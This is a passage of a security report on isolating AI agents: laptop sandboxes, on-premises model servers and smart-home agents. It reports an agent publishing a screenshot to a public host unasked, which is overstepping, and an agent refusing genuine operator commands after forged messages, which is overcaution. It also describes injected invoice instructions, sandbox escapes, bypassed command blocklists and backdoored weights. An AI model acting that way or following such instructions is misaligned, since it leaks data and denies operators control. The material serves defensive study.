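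On macOS, the usual sandboxing tool is Seatbelt. The harness starts a command with a profile that lists the files, connections and system functions it may use. Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and has officially discouraged its use since 2016, but *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, points out that Chrome still depends on it. They built the sandbox for the code editor Cursor and chose Seatbelt because containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.

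Linux offers two main sandboxing tools. Bubblewrap uses namespaces, as containers do, to start a command that can see only chosen folders, each either read-only or writable. Landlock lets a program have the kernel restrict file access for the program and everything it starts, and the program can't undo the restriction later. Products usually add a seccomp filter to either one. These tools start almost immediately because they don't boot a second kernel, but a flaw in the shared kernel can defeat them, as it can a container.

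### What Claude Code and Codex confine

Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents use the same tools with different defaults. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Permissions* from mid-2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Working folder and temporary folders |
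| What commands can read | Almost the whole computer, including credential files | The user can set up a profile that blocks reading outside the working folder |
| Network access for commands | Only websites that the user or the settings have approved | Off |
| If the sandbox isn't available | Runs commands without it, unless the user changes a setting | On macOS, refuses commands whose rules it can't enforce |
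| Windows without its Linux subsystem | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it and follow permission rules in the harness. Blocking a website for shell commands therefore doesn't block it for the tool that fetches pages. Hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, have the user's full access. So do local MCP servers, the helper programs that connect an agent to other services. If the invoice agent reached the accounting system through such a helper, a flaw in the helper could expose the user's whole account. Codex's sandbox also doesn't cover MCP servers, app connectors or browser control, which follow separate rules.

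Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a separate program that runs the entire agent, including its file tools, hooks and helpers, inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Anthropic tells users who turn off approval prompts to use a container, a virtual machine or this program, because too much of the agent runs outside the built-in sandbox.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox. Some ordinary tools fail inside it, and Docker doesn't work there. After a failure, Claude Code may ask to rerun the command without the sandbox. If the user has previously approved all commands of that kind, the rerun needs no new approval, so a permission given to avoid repeated questions can also let a command run outside the sandbox. Users can switch these retries off.

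Opening a malicious project was enough to trigger two earlier flaws in Claude Code. Before the user confirmed that they trusted the folder, one flaw let the project run code and the other let it send out data, including Anthropic keys. Rashidi checked both flaws against the US government's vulnerability database. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, researchers demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that needed an unsafe mode, so these flaws affected people who used the agents normally.

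### Approval prompts

A harness can also show the user a command and wait for approval before running it. This works only if the user reads the command and understands what it does. Betts and colleagues report that users inspect approval prompts less carefully as the prompts accumulate, and that the problem gets worse when someone runs several agents at once. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic and the company where Betts and colleagues work both sell coding agents and can observe how people use them, but Betts and colleagues don't report how often users approve a command without reading it.

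Cursor's agents interrupt users 40% less often with the sandbox than without it. TrueFoundry, a company that sells infrastructure for AI, reports that Anthropic saw 84% fewer permission prompts in internal tests of its own sandbox. With fewer prompts, users have more time for each one, but these figures don't show that they read them. Even a careful reader may learn little from a prompt. A request to run the invoice agent's script would probably show the script's name but not its contents, which could include the line that uploads the folder.

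Many harnesses keep lists of commands that may run without a prompt, or that may never run. But a command's name often doesn't show whether it is dangerous, because many programs do very different things depending on their options and settings. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public software projects, in which a language model proposed ways around each list and the proposals were tested in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed. When a list fails, an attacker's command may run without the user ever seeing a prompt.

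Codex can send approval requests to a second agent instead of the user. This reviewer looks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting changes that weaken security, and destructive actions. If the review fails or takes too long, the command doesn't run. The reviewer doesn't get tired, but it is also a language model, and an attacker may be able to influence what it reads. It checks only actions that need approval, so anything the sandbox permits runs unreviewed. OpenAI uses the reviewer for its own staff but also requires the sandbox and restricts which websites Codex can reach.

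### SideKernel

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for running Claude Code on a Mac. Prasakis wanted the agent to have its own kernel, and found the few free, open-source products that did this on a Mac cumbersome. Prasakis leaves open whether a microVM protects a Mac better than Seatbelt.

When the user starts SideKernel, it boots a small Linux virtual machine with Claude Code already installed and makes the current folder available inside it. A proxy on the Mac adds the user's Claude login to each request. If the agent needs a file from another folder, it has to ask, and the user approves the request in a macOS window. A single command blocks internet access except to the address of Anthropic's models.

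Before building it, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Twenty-six of the 68 (38%) currently ran them in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 (51%) had never done so. The most common reason, which 21 of the 35 gave, was that they had never considered it. Eleven didn't know of a good option, and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

These figures are only a rough guide. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so isolation is probably rarer among users in general. But seven of the 35 said that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so at least some of that group were protected. Cursor's own data suggest a similar level of use, with about a third of requests on supported systems running in its sandbox.

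The survey also asked current and former sandbox users what had caused them trouble. They complained most often about network connections, setting everything up again and sharing files. Prasakis turned these complaints into 23 tests, each checking whether a product has a particular feature.

| Tests | SideKernel | Docker Sandboxes | Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing files (9) | 8 | 6 | 5 |
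| Networking (5) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Setup (9) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total (23) | 19 | 19 | 12 |

Prasakis designed the tests, built one of the products and did the scoring, and lists this as a source of bias. The tests also count features but don't measure how easily people can use them. No independent users tried the products, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

Betts and colleagues judged virtual machines to be slow on a Mac, but their article gives no timings. Prasakis didn't measure speed either, so neither work shows whether that judgment is right. Only 4 of the 33 people in the survey who had used some kind of sandbox complained of slowness.

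SideKernel can block the internet but can't limit access to selected websites, which was one of the failed networking tests. The invoice agent therefore needs unrestricted internet access to post to an online accounting system. Docker Sandboxes can restrict the agent to chosen websites and lists the ones it has contacted.

### Files that other programs trust

Cohen and colleagues at the company Pillar Security found seven ways for coding agents to get past their sandboxes. In five of them, the agent wrote a file in the project folder, which it was allowed to do, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on that file with the user's full rights. Such programs are part of normal development. For example, an editor reads a project's settings to find out which tasks to run, and Git, the standard tool for recording versions of a project, can start helper programs named in its configuration.

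The other two findings didn't depend on such a file. One used Docker's background service, which can do things the agent isn't allowed to do. The other used a Seatbelt profile that allowed everything except an incomplete list of forbidden actions.

The table combines Pillar's results with the version numbers and company responses from *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026).

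| Product | What acted outside the sandbox | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The editor's hook system, using a settings file in the project | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Git, using a configuration folder with an unexpected name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor's Python extension, using a program file the agent had altered | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Codex CLI | Git, using settings changed by a command on the "safe" list | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
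| Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Fixed in Cursor; OpenAI called the report informational and Google's Gemini team pointed to its documentation |
| Google Antigravity | The editor's task runner, when the user next opened the project | Google rated it hard to exploit; no fix listed |
| Google Antigravity | The macOS program launcher | Google rated it hard to exploit; no fix listed |

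Google gave the low rating because the victim has to trust a project containing hidden instructions, or fall for some other deception. That makes the attack harder, but developers routinely download and open other people's projects, and they use agents partly to read unfamiliar files.

A microVM wouldn't have stopped the attacks that relied on a planted file. Suppose the agent runs in SideKernel, and an injected instruction makes it add a task to the project's editor settings. SideKernel shares the project folder in both directions, so the change appears on the Mac immediately. When the user opens the project in an editor on the Mac, the editor runs the task there. A stronger hypervisor would have made no difference, because the agent never attacked it. SideKernel's guarantee covers only the files outside the shared folder, and Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, change or destroy anything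 inside it.

Agent makers therefore block writes to certain files in the shared folder. Codex makes Git's folder and its own settings read-only. Zed, another code editor, never lets its agent write to Git's folder, even with the user's approval. Claude Code protects editor settings, Git hooks and the files from which it loads its own configuration. On Linux, it also deletes certain files that would turn the working folder itself into a Git folder. These lists help but can miss a file. One of the attacks on Cursor succeeded because the rules protected Git's folder only under its usual name.

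No such list can cover a coding agent's main output, which is code that the developer intends to run. OpenAI warns users to treat changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive because someone may later run them outside the sandbox. A developer can avoid this by testing the agent's code inside the sandbox, or by giving the agent a copy of the project and transferring only reviewed changes. Both take extra time, and a reviewer can miss a harmful line just as a user can miss one in a prompt. The solution is easier for the invoice agent, which only needs to read the folder and return one number, so the employee could share the folder as read-only.

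### Assistants that are always on

A coding agent usually works while its user is at the computer, but OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, runs continuously and takes requests through chat apps. Its central program, the gateway, receives the messages and passes them to the agent. The user may not be available when a message arrives, so the agent either waits for approval or relies on permission the user granted in advance.

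Anyone who can use the gateway's control port may be able to give the agent instructions directly, without hiding them in a document. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same computer. The project's container images accept them from other machines by default, and the guide tells operators to require a login there. An operator who runs such an image on a rented server without a login or a firewall could expose the agent to the internet.

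Chat apps give outsiders another way to reach the assistant. On most channels, OpenClaw answers a stranger's direct message with a pairing code and doesn't process the message until the owner approves the sender. In groups, it responds only where the owner has allowed it, and usually only when someone mentions it by name. On a few workplace channels, it trusts every member by default. Pairing doesn't stop an approved contact from forwarding a document that contains hidden instructions.

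OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator per gateway and isn't guaranteed to protect users of a shared gateway from each other. It isn't designed for an office where all the employees share one assistant. People who don't trust one another should have separate gateways and credentials, and ideally separate accounts or computers.

Skills can be malicious, and the software that installs and restricts them has also had flaws. GitLab lists one in which a skill's description could make the installer write files outside the skill's folder, although only an administrator could start that installation. Another affected the list of commands that OpenClaw runs without approval. OpenClaw checked a command's arguments before the shell expanded them, so the program could receive arguments that had not been checked.

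OpenClaw provides a command that checks an installation for risky settings and can correct some of them, and a checklist for making the gateway reachable from other machines. These help guard against setup mistakes, but they don't change how much the agent can reach once it follows an injected instruction. That depends on the account and computer it runs on. The most reliable way to limit it is to use a separate computer with its own accounts, provided the owner doesn't then log the assistant in to all the services they use.

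### The invoice agent on a laptop

Without a sandbox, the supplier's hidden instruction could make the agent read the invoices and nearly everything else the employee can open, including stored keys. The agent could then send these to any address, post a false total, change or delete the employee's files, or leave behind a file that another program runs after the agent has stopped. The employee would have a chance to notice if the harness asked for approval, but otherwise they would see only a normal reply. The company might never find out, because the agent's records would usually stay on the laptop, where the agent could alter them. With Codex's default settings, a script that tried to upload the invoices would fail unless the employee or the automatic reviewer approved the connection, but it could still alter the invoices in the working folder. Codex can send a record of its commands and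 approvals to a company server, but this is off by default.

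## On-premises datacenters

A coding agent on a laptop usually sends everything it reads to a model provider. An organisation that can't accept this can run the model on its own servers, next to its agents and data. It then controls all five parts of the agent and has to secure them.

### Why organisations run their own models

Microsoft's September 2026 guidance, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, gives five reasons for running AI locally: cost, choice of model, low latency, operation without a connection, and sovereignty, which means keeping data and systems under one's own legal and practical control. Rules may require an organisation with secret data to run AI locally. Purchased hardware costs almost as much idle as busy, so it saves money only if the agents keep it busy.

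Many of these organisations use models whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models as of 3 December 2026. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An organisation with little hardware has to use a smaller model, which is further behind.

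It also has to run everything around the model:

- The model files contain the weights, some settings and a chat template, which arranges messages in the form the model expects.
- The inference server loads these files and answers the harness's requests. vLLM, SGLang and Ollama are widely used examples.
- Graphics processors do the calculations, and their drivers run in the host's kernel.
- The agents need a harness and sandboxes, often on Kubernetes.
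- Internal services, such as e-mail, document stores and the accounting system, give the agents something to work with.

### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Organisations that had to keep their data on site used to be limited to open models, and mostly had to assemble the hardware and software themselves. Shirodkar (2025) pointed this out in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, which announced Google's alternative. Google Distributed Cloud lets customers run Gemini, a closed model, on Nvidia hardware in their own datacentres, on anything from a single server to hundreds of racks. SC Media lists several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early users.

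Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* offers Gemini in two kinds of datacenter. In a connected one, Google manages the hardware at the customer's site, which has a link to Google Cloud. The link lets Google help with maintenance, but the customer has to protect it and trust the people who use it. An air-gapped datacenter has no connection to Google Cloud or the internet and operates entirely within the customer's perimeter.

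People carry software into an air-gapped datacentre by hand. In *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google Cloud tells customers to download the software on a connected machine, carry it in on a portable drive and verify its checksum. The check is useful only if the expected checksum comes from a source the attacker can't change, because someone who replaces the software on the drive can also replace a checksum stored there. Google allows either SHA-256 or MD5 checksums, but SHA-256 is the better choice because attackers can make two different files with the same MD5 checksum.

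### What becomes safer and what becomes harder

When the model runs on site, the invoice text no longer goes to an outside provider. No other company's programs run on the same processors, which removes most opportunities for the shared-hardware attacks that worry cloud providers. An attacker also can't run up a cloud bill, but could still keep the graphics processors so busy that staff can't use them.

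In return, the organisation takes on work that a service like AgentCore would otherwise do, such as patching the kernel. It needs people who understand inference servers, graphics drivers and cluster networks, and a small IT department may have no such people.

Patches also tend to arrive late. *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a serious vLLM flaw published on 2 February 2026 and fixed in version 0.14.1. Red Hat, which sells products that contain vLLM, was still adding notices of fixes to the entry on 29 June, nearly five months later. An air-gapped customer then has to carry the update in. Microsoft adds that disconnected sites can't rely on the cloud to detect attacks, update policies or revoke trust in anything compromised.

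The internal network may also be a weakness. Some companies protect the edge of their network well but leave the inside flat, so any machine can contact almost any other. This helps an attacker who gets past the edge. It also helps one who injects instructions into an agent, because the agent already runs inside the network.

### Injected instructions without internet access

An on-premises agent is most useful when it can search the company's own systems. Google's product has ready-made connectors for several of these, including Jira for tickets and SharePoint for documents. Shirodkar explains that the search respects each user's access rights, but those rights can cover far more than a folder of invoices.

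An agent with no internet connection can still leak data if it can use the company's mail server or ticket system. The supplier's hidden instruction could make the agent e-mail the invoices out. It could also make the agent paste them into a reply on a support ticket that the supplier opened earlier, and the ticket system would send the supplier a copy. A firewall that blocks the agent's own connections wouldn't stop either leak, because the data leaves through a server that is allowed to contact outsiders.

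An air-gapped network has no such server. The supplier would need an accomplice inside or a way to get the data into a file that staff later carry out. An air gap therefore protects well against data theft, but much less well against false entries. Invoices still have to get in, and the hidden line comes in with them. It could make the agent change a supplier's bank details, and the next payment file that staff take to the bank would then direct money to the attacker.

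The agent could also save the instruction in a shared company document, where another agent with wider permissions might later read it. Microsoft warns that a signature can prove where a document came from but not that its content is safe for a model to read.

Microsoft's remedy is to put a mediator, an ordinary program, between the model and the systems it uses. Like a key-adding proxy, the mediator can check each request and withhold the credential. It also limits how often an action happens. For the invoice agent, it could allow one posting a month and no changes to bank details. Microsoft also calls for safeguards such as independent approval for actions with serious or irreversible consequences.

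### Flaws in inference servers

All the agents' prompts pass through the inference server. An attacker who takes it over can read them and change the model's replies, including its tool calls, and so influence every agent that uses the server. In 2026, researchers found serious flaws in all three popular inference servers.

The vLLM flaw from February caused the server to reveal a memory address in its error message when it received an invalid image. With that address, an attacker needed only about eight guesses to locate data in the server's memory, instead of about four billion. Combined with a memory error in an image decoder, the leak could let the attacker run code on the server. A supplier could send an invalid image as a scanned invoice but normally wouldn't see the error message. A script in the agent's sandbox would see it if the sandbox can contact the inference server directly.

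CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six flaws in SGLang on 30 July 2026. Several let an attacker run code on the server, in at least one case without logging in. Another let an attacker copy all the model's weights if the operator hadn't set any access keys. There were no patches at the time, and CERT/CC had tried and failed to coordinate with the developers. It advised operators to keep untrusted networks away from the server and switch off functions they didn't use. A separate CERT/CC notice describes an optional SGLang component that also let attackers run code, because it accepted data from the network without checking who had sent it.

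Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama that let attackers steal data from the server's memory without logging in. An attacker could supply a model file that declared more data than it contained. When Ollama converted the file, it read past the end and copied the memory beyond it into the new model. This could include other users' prompts and any keys in the server's environment. The attacker could then tell Ollama to upload the new model to an outside address. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw.

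An attacker must be able to reach the server to exploit any of these flaws directly. A firewall rule that lets only the harness connect to the inference server would therefore block the agent's scripts. The rule works before a patch exists, which matters most for SGLang and for air-gapped sites that update slowly.

### Servers open to the internet

Some operators leave their inference servers open to the whole internet. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day search for open Ollama servers, conducted with Censys, a company that scans the internet. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a later scan by the security company Rapid7. Censys has also counted AI software of all kinds, including automation tools and databases, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026).

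| What was counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama servers seen at least once | 293 days | 175,108 |
| Ollama servers that stayed reachable | The same 293 days | About 23,000 |
| Open Ollama servers in Rapid7's scan | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
| Servers exposing any AI-related software | July 2026 | 267,915 |

Cyera reports about 300,000 exposed Ollama servers but doesn't explain how it got that figure. The numbers don't show that exposure has fallen, because the first is a running total and Rapid7's comes from a single scan with a different method. Censys's broader count rose by 63% in nine months. None of these counts is limited to company datacentres, and 56% of the servers in SentinelOne's study were on the kind of telecom networks that serve homes.

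The sources also disagree about how the servers become exposed. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default, but SentinelOne and Cornelißen, who cites Ollama's documentation, both report that it accepts them only from the computer it runs on. The confusion may come from Docker, because Ollama's example Docker command opens the port to other machines. Docker's traffic also bypasses ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, so an administrator who has blocked the port in ufw may wrongly believe that the server is closed.

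Strangers find open servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the security company Vectoral put online in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 IP addresses, but only about 6% of those addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything. Most requests were only probes, such as requests to list the available models.

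Rapid7 found signs of outside access, such as models loaded from unknown addresses, on 4,209 (54.8%) of the 7,675 servers it studied. On 55 servers, model names contained encoded paths to password files and similar targets, which doesn't prove that the attackers obtained the data. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) documents attacks that went further, in which attackers exploited LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models, stole credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

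SentinelOne is most concerned about the 48% of servers that advertise tool calling, which it says can execute code and use outside systems. That probably overstates the danger. A server can advertise tool calling because its model can write tool calls, but a harness still has to carry them out. The figure doesn't show how many servers had a harness attached.

### Tampered model files

Model files usually come from public collections such as Hugging Face, and an attacker can tamper with them, most directly by adding code. Some models come with small programs that the inference server must run to load them, and some older weight files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands as the file opens. An organisation that loads a tampered file gives the attacker access to the server before any agent sends a prompt.

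vLLM has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that is meant to block programs supplied with a model. It has failed more than once:

- NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* records that versions from 0.10.1 ran certain supplied programs at start-up without checking the setting. Version 0.14.0 fixed this.
- Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes two model types, NemotronVL and KimiK25, for which vLLM always behaved as if the user had allowed the programs.

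A different check didn't run when operators used Python's optimised mode, which skips a class of tests meant for developers. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) explains that anyone who published a malicious model could then run code on a server that loaded it, until version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw. One of the six SGLang flaws also involved code in weight files. Operators can avoid much of this risk by choosing formats that store only numbers and by loading new models first in a sandbox with no network access. The loader for a numbers-only format can still have flaws, as Ollama's did.

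An attacker can also change the model's behaviour by altering its weights instead of its code. The altered model might work normally until its input contains a certain phrase. Nobody can spot this by reading billions of weights, and ordinary tests won't reveal it unless they happen to include the phrase.

Changing the chat template is easier. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) reports a flaw in how NemoClaw set up Ollama on Windows. A malicious web page could reach the local server and write hidden instructions into a model's template. These instructions were not visible to the agent software, and they applied to every later conversation, even if the user deleted the current one and started again.

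### Attestation

An organisation needs a way to check that a server is running the software it approved before it hands over keys or a valuable model. Attestation provides signed evidence from the hardware of what the machine is running. In outline, it works like this:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before running it, beginning with a part of the hardware that the software can't change. A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if a single character of the software does. The hardware stores the results where later software can't rewrite them.
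2. A separate program, the verifier, sends the machine a random number and asks for a report.
3. The hardware combines the measurements with the random number and signs them with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.
4. The verifier checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and compares the measurements with an approved list.
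5. If everything matches, a key server releases the key that decrypts the model weights, in a form that only this machine can use. Otherwise the weights stay encrypted.

Microsoft recommends treating this release as temporary, since the machine's state can change after the check. It also recommends that each model file carry evidence of where and how it was built, because an approved machine could otherwise load a poisoned model.

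Once the weights are decrypted into memory, an administrator of the host could normally read them. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting a virtual machine's memory with keys held in the processor. The protection has to include the graphics processor and its connection to the rest of the machine, or the weights are exposed there. Google's product combines confidential computing with Nvidia's hardware. This protects the customer's data from the customer's own administrators and should also help protect Google's weights from the customer.

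Someone with physical access can defeat some of these protections. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from an Intel machine, which let them forge attestation reports and get around Nvidia's protection for graphics processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist such physical attacks, so preventing them depends on physical security such as locked racks and cameras. In a customer's datacentre, these measures do little to protect a model provider that doesn't trust the customer, because the customer's own staff are the people most able to carry out the attack.

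Attestation also doesn't prevent the approved agent, running the approved model on a genuine chip, from following the hidden instruction in the invoice.

### Three agents on one machine

An organisation can run a whole agent system without any outside AI service. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) built such a system in April from three open-source agents (OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent), each with its own downloadable model. The agents and their user talked in a chat room on a private server. Each agent, the chat server and the Ollama server that ran the models had its own gVisor sandbox. Together the models used about 173 GB of memory on eight graphics cards.

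The design also separates some of the tools. Hermes Agent ran commands through Docker. Docker access would normally give it control of the host, but the Docker service ran inside a gVisor sandbox, so an attacker who took it over would control only that sandbox. Perot and Chen didn't fully trust the web browser, so they built it in a temporary sandbox and ran it in another.

They call the setup contrived and wanted mainly to show that gVisor can run all these programs. They used a rented Google virtual machine with internet access, though the same software would run on a company's own server. They switched off several login checks to keep the demonstration simple, and warn readers not to do the same. Their Docker command for starting Ollama opens its port to other machines. A cloud firewall may block such connections, but someone who runs the same command on an office server could expose the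 models to the whole internal network.

An agent can leak data even when it uses a local model and runs in a strong sandbox. In one case, a user asked the agent OpenClaw for a screenshot of a web page, but OpenClaw's interface couldn't display the picture. The agent uploaded it to a public image-hosting service without being told to and replied with the link. The picture showed gVisor's public website, so no harm resulted. If it had shown an invoice, the agent would have published confidential data without any attacker involved.

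Perot and Chen recommend keeping credentials outside the agent's main sandbox, along with the program that enforces the agent's permissions. They describe gVisor as necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't decide what an agent should be allowed to do.

### The invoice agent in an on-premises datacentre

Suppose the agent and its model run on the company's own servers, and the agent's sandbox has no internet connection. The supplier's hidden instruction could make the agent read the invoices and anything else its account can open in the company's internal systems. The agent couldn't upload the files directly, but it could e-mail them if it has access to a mail server. It could also post a false total or, with the necessary permission, change a supplier's bank details. An air-gapped datacentre would keep the e-mail from leaving but wouldn't prevent the false entries. The employee would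 see a normal reply. The mail server and the accounting system would normally keep records that the agent can't alter, but no outside provider would be monitoring them, so the company would learn of the attack only if its own staff checked the records.

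## Phones, home hubs and robots

Edge devices rarely have the locked room, reliable power or wired network that an on-premises server usually has. *Agentic Edge AI* (Huq and Reyes) describes devices that sense, decide and act on their own hardware and use the cloud only for heavier work. Its examples include smartwatches, security cameras, home robots and delivery vehicles.

These devices have little memory and often run on batteries. Strangers can touch them, their wireless connections drop, and many go for long periods without an update. Many can also move or unlock things, so an attack can have effects that restoring a backup won't reverse, such as a burglary.

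### The models that fit

A model's weights normally have to fit in the device's working memory, alongside everything else the device is running. A model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) takes 6 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 1.5 GB if the maker compresses each parameter to 4 bits.

Apple has a compressed model of this size for its devices. Its most capable chips can also run a 20-billion-parameter model, which would need about 10 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. Apple therefore keeps that model in flash storage and loads only the parts that suit the prompt, so 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at a time. For complex reasoning and agents that use tools, Apple uses its largest server model.

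Google's on-device model, Gemini Nano, was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Its next generation comes in two versions, based on Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). E2B has roughly 2 billion effective parameters and E4B roughly 4 billion. Much smaller models can do narrow jobs. The Decoder describes one with 270 million parameters that passes a user's commands to other phone apps.

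A phone or hub can therefore handle simple requests alone, but an agent that plans long tasks usually still needs a model elsewhere. A device with barely enough room for one model also can't run a second model, like Codex's automatic reviewer, to check the first. For robots, Huq and Reyes advise running urgent tasks, such as stopping for an obstacle, on board, because even a few hundred milliseconds of network delay could be too long.

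### Devices within reach of strangers

A visitor who is alone with a home hub for a few minutes may be able to connect a cable to its debugging port or remove its storage. If the storage isn't encrypted, the visitor can copy the Wi-Fi password and the agent's keys and use them later from somewhere else. They could also install altered software and put the hub back. A thief who steals a phone has more time to try the same attacks.

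Sometimes an attacker only has to be nearby. Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you* (2024) describes how the researcher Dennis Giese took over Ecovacs vacuums and lawnmowers through Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Because lawnmowers work outdoors, a passer-by may be close enough to attack one this way. A robot that can read text with its camera can also pick up an injected instruction from a note taped to a wall.

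### How MQTT carries commands

Many home devices exchange messages through MQTT, a simple protocol designed for sensors and other small devices. A central program called the broker receives every message and passes it on. Each message has a topic, which works like an address. To unlock an office door, the system might do the following:

1. The program that controls the lock subscribes to the topic "office/door/command".
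2. The agent publishes the message "unlock" under that topic.
3. The broker forwards the message to every subscriber, including the lock's program.
4. The lock moves, and its program publishes the new state under another topic.

A client can also subscribe to many topics at once with a wildcard, and "#" alone covers nearly every topic on the broker. None of these four steps proves who sent the command. A broker can require a login and limit which topics each client may read or write, but the operator has to set those rules.

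### A home run by three agents

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, tested a system that they already used every day for home automation. It had three OpenClaw agents, each on its own computer:

- A Mac mini ran the broker and the agent that directed the others, which used Claude Opus 4.6.
- A Moto G35 phone ran a mobile agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro.
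- A small Intel PC ran an agent with GPT-5.2 and connected all three to the home's devices through Home Assistant, an open-source control program.

The devices were five lights, three switches, two motion sensors, a camera, a speaker and a microphone. The computers communicated over a private encrypted network, so the broker wasn't open to the internet. Two more computers joined later, including a Pixel 4 phone from 2019. Old phones make cheap hubs, but Google no longer updates this one, so it won't fix any remaining security flaws.

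The researchers first checked 100 ordinary commands, and every one included a sender, a time and an identifier. They then tried four kinds of improper message: one without a sender, one with a false sender, a copy of an earlier command, and a command sent directly to a safety-critical topic. The broker accepted them all. The sender's name was only text in the message, and nothing checked it.

An attacker would first need access to the broker, perhaps through a stolen phone or a malicious skill on one agent. The attacker could then impersonate every other agent. Messages sent directly to an agent's inbox also bypassed the copy of the traffic the researchers used for supervision.

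After receiving the forged messages, the Mac mini's agent unexpectedly began to treat all MQTT traffic as hostile. It refused genuine commands from its operator until a person confirmed them through the chat app Telegram. An attacker could therefore lock owners out of their system with a few obvious fakes. An ordinary control program wouldn't react this way, because it doesn't judge whether a message sounds suspicious.

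The agents also lost track of what information the others had. They copied task details into their messages, and within minutes the copies no longer matched. The researchers fixed this by adding a shared repository that records each change and who made it.

### Can a monitor stop a door lock?

Zhan and colleagues timed 150 commands that switched a light, from the moment the agent sent the command until Home Assistant confirmed the result.

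| Step | Average | 95% of runs took at most |
|---|---|---|
| The message reaches the broker | 36.4 ms | 38 ms |
| Home Assistant reads the light's state | 28.6 ms | 31 ms |
| Home Assistant switches the light | 27.6 ms | 64 ms |
| Home Assistant confirms the new state | 24.1 ms | 31 ms |
| Whole sequence | 116.7 ms | 152 ms |

The researchers estimate that a door lock needs about 500 ms to move and a motorised valve 1 to 2 seconds. They conclude that a safety monitor could detect a bad command and stop it before the lock or valve finishes moving. The testbed had no lock or valve, so this conclusion combines measured times for a light with estimated times for the lock and valve.

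After noticing the command, the monitor still has to decide what to do and send a command of its own. If it detects the first command only from the confirmation, after 117 ms, and its own command takes another 117 ms, then for a lock it has 500 − 2 × 117 = 266 ms to decide. If both commands take 152 ms, it has 196 ms.

| Device | Time to act | Time left to decide | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
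| Door lock | About 500 ms | About 266 ms | A simple automatic rule |
| Motorised valve | 1 to 2 seconds | About 0.8 to 1.8 seconds | A simple rule, or a fast model if the valve is slow |
| Solid-state relay (an electronic switch with no moving parts) | Under 5 ms | None | Only a check before the command |

A language model would be too slow to protect the lock. *HearthNet*, a follow-up paper by Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that each model call typically took 1 to 5 seconds. A person reading alerts would be even slower. The table also assumes that the lock can reverse mid-movement. A monitor that watches the broker directly would detect the command about 80 ms sooner, which helps with the lock but not the relay.

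Checking a command before it reaches the device avoids the race, so the check can take as long as necessary. This works for relays as well as locks. Monitoring afterwards is still useful, because relocking a door after two seconds is safer than leaving it open all night.

### When the connection drops

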